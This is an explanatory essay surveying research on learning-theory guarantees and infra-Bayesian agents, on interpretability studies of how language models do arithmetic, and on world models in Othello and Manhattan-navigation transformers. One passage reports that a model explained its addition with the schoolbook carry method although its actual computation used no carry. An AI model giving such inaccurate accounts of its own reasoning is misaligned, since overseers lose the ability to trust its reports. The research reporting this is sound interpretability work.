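A learner with a proved guarantee can still fail badly if its environment is outside the hypothesis class. Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Action X always gives a loss of 0 and action Y a loss of 1. After each action the agent also sees a 0 or a 1, which does not affect its loss. The hypothesis class contains all bandits, which are environments like the bird's lever box, where each action has fixed probabilities for what the agent sees next. The agent's policy is to play Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to play X forever after the first break in the pattern.

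This policy has low regret in every bandit. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern has an even chance of breaking at each step, so the policy plays Y twice on average. In the worst bandit, the average is about 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the regret is about 0.02, and it approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. But if the observations alternate, the policy plays Y forever and its regret is 1, the largest possible. Adding a little noise to the environment does not prevent this failure, because Matolcsi's policy can also keep playing Y through a slowly growing number of breaks in the pattern and still have low regret in every bandit.

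A broader class has the same problem with sequences outside it. Suppose the class contains every environment that a finite-state machine can produce, including the alternating one, and the agent has to predict a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the zeros are at 4, 8, 9, 12, 16 and so on.) No finite-state machine can produce this sequence indefinitely, so a policy can have low regret throughout the class and still guess every digit wrong, including every fourth digit, which is always 0.

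Matolcsi calls the alternating example somewhat contrived and sees no clear reason why training would produce such a policy. The objection is fair, since a trained network is unlikely to fail on exactly the square-free numbers. But the example still shows that low regret in a broad class does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it.

An infra-Bayesian agent gets some protection here. One of its hypotheses might say that every fourth digit is 0 and let an adversary called Murphy choose the rest. Matolcsi shows in *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* that an agent with low regret for this hypothesis must predict at least a quarter of the square-free sequence correctly. If it got fewer right, Murphy could choose the other digits to match that sequence, and the agent would do much worse than by guessing 0 at every fourth digit.

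Getting a quarter of the digits right is a low bar, since flipping a coin would get half of them right. It also doesn't matter which quarter the agent gets right. The agent can meet the bar by guessing 1 every time, which is right for about 61% of the digits but wrong for every fourth one. Matolcsi would have preferred a guarantee that the agent learns the obvious pattern. Kosoy answers that overall success is what matters, and that a wrong guess at one digit might make others easier to predict.

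How well the agent is protected depends on how detailed its hypotheses are. Suppose that playing Y still adds 1 more to the agent's loss than playing X, and that each 1 the agent sees now adds 10. The policy plays Y only while it sees the square-free sequence. Under a hypothesis that fixes only every fourth digit at 0, Murphy can fill the other places with 1s, for a loss of 7.5 a round. Producing the square-free sequence gives a loss of only 7.08, with 6.08 from the 1s and 1 from playing Y. Murphy has no reason to exploit the flaw, so a policy with low regret for this hypothesis can have it. Under a hypothesis that also fixes every ninth digit at 0, filling the free places with 1s gives a loss of only 6.67. Exploiting the flaw now raises the agent's loss by 0.41 a round, so a policy with low regret for this hypothesis can't have the flaw.

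### The hot stove

Matolcsi illustrates this gap with a story. An agent has learned that a stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. None of its hypotheses explains these events, and it values the sunshine and the coin together more than an unburnt hand. A hostile opponent would not have given the agent so much just to tempt it into one burn. The history is therefore too improbable under every hypothesis to affect regret. The guarantee no longer constrains what the agent does next, so the agent might touch the stove.

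In the comments, Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already done its exploring, and that it was odd for the weather to cancel what it had learned. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm meeting the bound would occasionally pick a hypothesis plausible given its observations and follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

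Kosoy then tried to rule out the behaviour with a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when the environment becomes slightly noisy. Kosoy withdrew this requirement because two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses can never permanently stop touching the stove, since touching it might always help in some undiscovered way.

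Matolcsi had considered another repair, a hypothesis that the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove stays below some limit. But the averaging period is hard to choose. Any fixed period fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A period tied to the agent's lifespan makes learning impossible. For instance, a stove might burn the agent for half its expected life and then turn everything to gold, and the agent could find out only by being burnt for that long.

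I think Kosoy is right that good algorithms would rarely behave like this. But Kosoy concedes Matolcsi's point about what the guarantee covers. If a network satisfied an infra-Bayesian guarantee, we could not conclude from that alone that it keeps acting on what it has learned when its surroundings become unexpectedly pleasant.

### What caution costs

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built simple infra-Bayesian agents and compared them with Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. As a check, they first gave both kinds the same hypotheses, with no uncertainty left to worst-case reasoning, and the two behaved identically.

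In the next test, one lever paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism reset the probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever, because its worst case is better. This loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the other lever, while always choosing the first can lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents here started out certain of one particular pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with belief spread evenly over the allowed range would also choose the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing in this test and would stay with the second lever however often the first paid better, since a hostile mechanism could lower the first lever's probability as soon as the agent switched.

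The agent also found the best policy in a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts more money in a box if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller prize behind. The researchers gave the agent the full rules and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn there either.

The most informative test included traps. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 lever sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. (The reported losses imply 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this on each pull.) The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which lever was the 0.7 lever but not to whether the world was risky, and it planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, which was either correct or badly wrong.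 The table gives the median total regret for the Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the best expected result.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent, right prior | Bayesian agent, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | not reported |

In mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent that expected safety had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Posterior sampling barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2. But a Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the benefit of the infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case rule was protection against a bad prior.

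In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian agent. Its regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse lever in 99 of the 100 rounds, at 0.4 a round. The agent learned which lever gave the higher reward and then avoided it. Always pulling the higher-reward lever loses 9.6 a round in a risky world (one with traps), while always avoiding it loses 0.4 a round in a safe one, so caution is better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

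Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds are still linear, so they grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world the agent keeps losing about 0.4 a round because it never pulls the better lever often enough to learn that it is harmless. For a learner in the theory's sense, average regret would shrink towards zero. These agents are therefore evidence that people can build the worst-case rule and that it works as intended in tiny problems, but they provide little evidence about whether large networks follow anything like it.

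### Tests that could separate the accounts

Brittleness alone does not favour the heuristics account, because a system can have a real model of its environment and still fail to recognise that environment when its colours change. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planners built around explicit world models succeed much less often after even mild changes in a scene's appearance. The initial drop in performance after a shift is therefore weak evidence, and a good test has to track performance as the system gains experience.

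Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, used 20 small video games to measure how many times a model had to see a rule operate before it could predict the rule's effect reliably. The model trains on other games and then has to predict the next frame of a new one. They identified 69 rules in the games' code, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. They scored only the cells that each rule changed, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right.

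The model predicted 18.4% of the changed cells correctly with its weights frozen and 69.1% when it kept training during the game. A lookup method that searched earlier frames for a matching patch got 32.9%, so storing past cases does not explain most of the improvement. An untrained copy that also learned during the game got 35.0%, which means that earlier training on other games had made the model better at learning new ones. But removing a rule's own occurrences from the training during a game left accuracy on that rule near the frozen level. The heuristics account predicts this rule-by-rule recovery, though a general learner would also need separate evidence for unrelated rules.

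The frozen model saw only three frames at a time, so it had little chance to learn from its input. A network with fixed weights that reads a long history needs a different test. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), language models train on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then play others, such as Mastermind and mazes, over several episodes. A fixed strategy for Blackjack doesn't help in Mastermind, but a language model may have read about Mastermind and might improve by choosing among strategies it already had. Newly invented games avoid this problem, and *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) proposes judging AI systems by how they learn such games.

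The best evidence for a general learner would be a network with fixed weights that learns a newly invented rule from a few examples and applies it to cases unlike those examples. It should also do this for many unrelated rules, learning each nearly as fast as the task allows. The strongest evidence against the claim that capable systems must be general learners would be a system that everyone agrees is capable but that keeps making the same mistakes in a simple new environment despite plenty of feedback. The two-action game could serve as that environment, with Y as the better action after training in which X nearly always was.

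## How language models do arithmetic

Addition has exact rules, so researchers can work out in advance what a lookup table, a collection of heuristics and an algorithm would each compute. They have looked for all three inside networks. Some report many small rules and others report compact procedures, sometimes in the same network.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. In Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model with eight billion weights, every whole number up to 999 is one token. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and each layer in turn adds to these lists. Attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's. Each neuron reads one token's state at a time and, when active, adds its own fixed pattern to that state. The network then uses the last token's state to score every possible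 next token. In the experiments below, the network's answer is usually the highest-scoring token.

To find out what a network's parts do, researchers often use activation patching. They might run the network on 226 − 68 and on 21 + 17, then repeat the first run with one neuron's activity replaced by its value from the second. If the score for 158 falls and the score for 38 rises, the neuron helps produce the answer. In an ablation, they set a part's activity to zero or its average and measure how much accuracy drops. Since a neuron always adds the same pattern, they can also feed that pattern straight into the network's last step to see which answers the neuron promotes. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from the internal state. A successful probe means the state contains the information, but the network may not use it.

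### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues used all of these methods on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts looked like "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four operations. Llama 3 8B got 97% of the additions right and 84% of the multiplications.

In that model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and neurons in the second half of the network's layers compute the answer there. These parts alone account for 96% of the model's performance. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers matter much.

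The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons fitted at least one type of rule. Some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or has digits that match a pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place. Others respond when the two numbers are equal. For division, some neurons also promote a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

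One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it promotes every answer in that range. For 226 − 68, it promotes 158 and 30 other numbers. Rules of the other types can narrow these down to the correct answer. A rule for even results and a rule for results that leave a remainder of 3 after division by 5 would together leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for a 5 in the tens place would then leave only 158.

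Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the sums that type covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut accuracy on other sums by less. In another test, switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The damage was therefore concentrated where the heuristics account predicts.

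Llama 3 8B's errors fit less well with the idea that its rules leave gaps. On average, more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. So in this range, the model's rules overlap on nearly every sum, but their combined support sometimes favors a wrong answer.

The classification also depends on human judgement. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts the neuron contributed to most. They acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a network.

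Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the rules as they formed. The earliest copy with good arithmetic came after 23,000 training steps, and the last after 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain to the end supplied an average of 79% of the rules' contribution, and switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism or that an algorithm later took over. But the finished Pythia got only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right, so these findings describe the development of a model that never mastered the task.

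In a 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Yonatan Belinkov, one of the researchers, described the mechanism as neither memorization nor generalization but "kind of in between". The circuit's size supports this description. A table of sums for every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 300 would need 90,601 entries, while the addition circuit has about 3,200 important neurons in its later layers.

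### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

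Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, but when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its reply described the method taught in school, including the carry. The model's explanation therefore did not show how it had computed the answer.

The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where the model had to predict the end of an observation that began at minute 6. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

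The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. To complete a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, it computes 9 and then outputs 27.

The entry for 6 and 9 is hard to describe as a narrow rule, because it applies to one pair of numbers in 50, regardless of their size or the subject of the text, much like a lookup in column addition. The estimate limits the method. To add two 20-digit numbers this way, the model would need an estimate of the sum to within five, which is nearly the exact answer.

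### Numbers on circles

Other models also handle rough size and exact remainders separately. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, after further training on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. They read the model's best answer after each layer and found that in the middle layers it was often wrong but within ten of the right number.

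When a language model computed 15 + 93, most blocks of neurons raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Attention heads and a few blocks of neurons raised the scores of every number that has the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2 or 10. For example, the neurons in one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and those in a later layer raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. A plot of the scores against the possible answers looks like a sum of waves. A long wave has a broad peak around 108, and short waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 have sharp peaks at regular intervals. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

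These waves depended on the model's earlier training on ordinary text. The same network trained on sums from scratch developed only the long waves and was less accurate. The network trained from scratch reached perfect accuracy on new sums when it was given a pretrained network's representations of numbers. The ability to add therefore depends partly on how a network represents numbers, which it learns from text that is mostly not about addition.

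Such a representation can be pictured as a set of clock dials. The number 17 points to 7 on a dial with 10 positions and to 17 on a dial with 100. The small dial gives the last digit exactly, while the large one gives only the rough size, because 16, 17 and 18 sit very close together on it. Adding 5 moves the pointer on each dial forward five positions.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers by combining the helices that represent them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model's internal state for a number is close to a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Neurons in five middle layers then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Removing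 the helix from a number's state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state.

This account still has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they say rotation may be one of several methods the models use. Rotation also explained less of what Llama does than of what GPT-J does. They tested only numbers below 100, and GPT-J got 80.5% of those sums right with instructions in the prompt. When Nikankin and colleagues tested it on numbers up to 300 without instructions, it got only 23% of the additions right.

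### A network that memorizes first

The clearest case of an algorithm comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to do modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

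The network soon got every training pair right but nearly all unseen pairs wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. Take 60 + 70. The ordinary sum is 130, so the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The network places each number on a circle with 113 positions, moving 14 positions for every unit. The number 60 moves 840 positions, which is seven full turns and 49 more, and 70 ends up at position 76. As angles, these are x = 156.1° and y = 242.1°. The network stores only the sine and cosine of each angle, and it combines them with the rule for adding angles:

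cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786

The matching rule for sines gives 0.619. Together, the two values identify the point at position 12. This is the position of 17, because 17 × 14 = 238, which is two full turns of 113 plus 12.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the point for the sum. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 9 and 25 are one position away on this circle and score 0.998. The network therefore uses four more circles, on which adding 1 moves a number 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total, the next-highest answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6, and 9 and 25 score about 1.4.

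Several tests support this reconstruction. Removing the five circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other components of this kind slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with scores from the formula cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its previous value.

They also measured how strongly each mechanism contributed during training. The circles grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. That accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, had removed the memorized answers. Without a penalty of this kind, the network did not make the jump. Good scores on the training data therefore did not reveal that the network at first relied on a table of memorized answers, and later also contained a general method that was still too weak to determine its answers.

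The experiment shows that gradient descent can find an algorithm when a task is small and training strongly discourages storing answers. A language model's training data contains a much smaller share of the possible sums, mixed in with a great deal of other text, so the result doesn't imply that the model will also switch from storing answers to using an algorithm.

### One mechanism at two levels

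The reports of heuristics and of circles conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that reads from a circle with period 2 will respond to every even result, so a plot of its activity will look like a rule about remainders. An apparent rule about a range of results could likewise come from a wave with a long period or from the linear part of the helix.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) offers the best evidence for this reading. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers copied the internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition, the model answered 14. Even when the model had named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months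 after October, the copied state gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

Only 28 neurons in one layer do most of this adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group works on a circle with its own period, from 2 up to 100. Two of the neurons handle parity (whether a number is odd or even). Without them, some of the score moves from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

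Plots of these neurons show simple patterns, but the neurons are better described as parts of one procedure that covers all sums of two numbers up to 100 than as independent narrow rules. The pair for odd and even matters for every sum, and no group can find an answer without the others.

To confirm that the circles drive the answers, Feucht and colleagues also changed them directly. The predicted month changed, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal. For that reason, Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the picture compelling but incomplete in its account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

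The circles don't explain everything Nikankin and colleagues found. One neuron they identified responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by eight, which fits none of the periods above. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation, so the neurons used for multiplication and addition overlap only partly.

A mechanism can also look messier than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how small networks that multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier studies had found waves of every frequency in such networks and suggested that they used a less orderly method than networks that add, but the pattern became simple once the researchers sorted the numbers by their exponents. Some of the neurons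 that now look like a bag of separate rules may therefore belong to a procedure that nobody has yet described. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits for the same modular sums by changing the training settings, so two networks may use different methods for the same task.

### Longer numbers

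All the mechanisms described so far work on numbers that fit in one token. For longer numbers, a model has to match up several tokens and carry between them.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models trained on sums of up to N digits fail catastrophically at N + 1 digits or more. It attributes this to the way transformers encode positions, which works badly at distances they never saw in training. The heuristics account also predicts an abrupt failure, but a network that had learned to add column by column would fail too if it could not find the right columns, which makes the failure weaker evidence for heuristics.

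The accuracy of large models declines more gradually. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits each, asking for just the answer. Every model without a way to run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those of GPT-5 and 92% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

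In one kind of error, the model lines up the two numbers wrongly, as if one of them had extra zeros at the end. This seems to come from how the models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 5,347 becomes 534 and 7, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

In the other kind of error, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These errors were largely independent of one another, which fits an algorithm with occasional slips better than a set of rules for a limited range of numbers.

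These errors still suggest some estimation. Models write the answer from left to right, so they have to predict each carry before they write the digits to its right. If a model predicts a carry from the rough size of the digits to the right, it should make the most mistakes when they add up to 9 or 10, because those totals are closest to the point where a carry begins. A model that looked up each column exactly would not make more mistakes on those totals.

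A single model may also switch between methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as problems get longer. Gemini Flash and DeepSeek followed it on ordinary addition, but Gemini Pro's errors were erratic. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt forced it to split the numbers into digits and add them by a fixed procedure, its errors followed the formula too. Because the prompt supplied that procedure, the experiment gives little evidence about which methods Gemini Pro uses without it.

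### Sums in written steps

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in the tests by Bie and colleagues when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Models can also write out a calculation step by step in words and digits, so that each step becomes part of the input for the next. This works well for column addition, since models can already add single digits and the written steps include the carries.

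It is less clear what happens inside the network as it writes out the steps of a calculation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) surveys studies of intermediate values in arithmetic. In some of these studies, models compute partial answers as they write the steps. Other models can learn to compute partial answers internally if training gradually removes the written steps, but models that learn multi-step arithmetic from scratch without writing the steps rely on shortcuts.

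In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in both places. Dalton gave sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers to copies of Olmo 3 7B that its developers had published from each late stage of training. The first of these stages trains the model on example answers, the second on judgements of which of two answers is better, and the third on rewards for answers that a program can check.

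Probes could read the carries from the internal state about equally well after the first stage and after the last, but attempts to change them rarely produced the expected answer. Dalton prepared 64 pairs of sums in which flipping one carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Copying the internal activity from one sum of a pair into the other never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced it in 1.6% of cases after the first stage and 12.5% after the last. Either the network doesn't use these carries as a school method would, or it stores them in a form that the methods missed.

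The written carries had a clearer effect. When Dalton blocked the model's access to a statement that used a carry, its later predictions changed more than when a random statement was blocked. This was true after the second and third stages of training. The quality of the written steps also mattered more than which copy of the model read them. When Dalton gave each copy steps that another had written, all three did best with steps from the final stage.

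After the final stage, writing out the steps raised accuracy by a modest 6.2 percentage points over giving only the answer, which was not significantly more than the gain after the first stage. This comparison covers only sums that the model finished both ways, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums. Still, the best evidence for a step-by-step algorithm in this model comes from the text it writes. The network only has to carry out each short step, and the rules and circles that researchers have found in other models would be enough for that.

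## Whether networks trained on games and routes learn a model of them

Language models learn from text about thousands of subjects, so nobody can write a complete description of the world it covers. Board games and street maps are much simpler, and researchers know the rules or the streets exactly. They can therefore train a network only on lists of moves or turns, then look inside it for a model of the game or the city.

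### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the discs' current colours.

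*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was only a list of the squares where the players had put their discs, and the network was trained to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. The researchers also trained a copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

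They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal state. The best probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong, against about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% wrong. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes also work if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

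To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

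### Many local rules

These experiments don't show how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board from the moves. In 2024 another group of researchers published an interim report on how it does this.

They traced one rule through the first two layers. It applies when the opponent has just played A4, on the edge of the board, and there are discs on the next two squares, B4 and C4. The network then shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But D4 may be empty, and the move may have been legal only because it trapped a disc on the diagonal, at B5. The discs on B4 and C4 then keep their colour, and the rule gets them wrong if they belong to the player about to move. In such cases later layers corrected the error, so the network took longer to reach the right board.

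The researchers also studied how the network works out the legal moves from the board. A disc placed on a corner can trap between one and six discs along each of three lines, which makes 18 patterns that allow a move there. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. In three layers, the researchers found single neurons that detect 75% of them almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move it supports by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which is useful because edge squares are rarely legal early in the game.

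The rule about A4 is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it is useful in some positions and wrong in others. Each pattern, however, makes its move legal on every board that contains it. Together the patterns cover every legal move, so this part of the network resembles a small but nearly complete lookup table.

The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single short algorithm. They also worried that the network, with 25 million weights, was much too large for the game. A smaller network might have had to find a more compact solution.

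A commenter under the report doubted that a transformer of this shape could do much better. The obvious program updates the board after each move, using the board from the previous update. A full game has 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it cannot make all these updates one after another. It also finishes computing the boards for all moves at the same depth, so it cannot use the finished boards for earlier moves to compute the latest one. It has to use partly finished estimates, such as the rule about A4. The commenter also questioned whether one general rule, applied separately at every square, would take less computation than a separate rule for each square.

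This objection weakens the inference from the rules, though it does not cast doubt on the rules themselves. If Othello-GPT had no feasible alternative, its heuristics are little evidence of which solution training finds when both kinds are possible. A probe would also read the board equally well whether the network had computed it with one procedure or with hundreds of rules that correct one another's mistakes, so an accurate internal board is compatible with both accounts of capable networks.

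### A taxi in Manhattan

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns with room for 1,000 discs each. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

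Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. One network was trained only on shortest routes and another on random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were possible, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

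Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in exactly the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. Some streets labeled northwest ran east, and some passed over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

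Finally, they forced the taxis to take detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides the networks completed without an illegal turn.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
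| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 67% of such rides would have no detour, close to the 69% that the first network completed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the rides that had one fail. The network was nearly perfect on ordinary trips, and the heuristics account predicts this kind of abrupt failure.

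The network trained on random walks is a harder case. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internals and found a good map. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They could also change the position the network represented, by subtracting the pattern for the taxi's actual position and adding the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network's next move was then the one that leads to the destination from the new position. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections. The network also represents the direction of the destination. Without this representation, the turns were still legal but the taxi rarely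 reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to mistakes about the taxi's position. The network packs its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a space of about 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position gets weaker, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that exists only at that other intersection. Positions this late in a ride and this far from the destination make up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the signal for the true position throughout raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. With frequent detours, however, the share rose only from 63% to 72%, so the weak signal at that point in the network explains only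 part of the problem.

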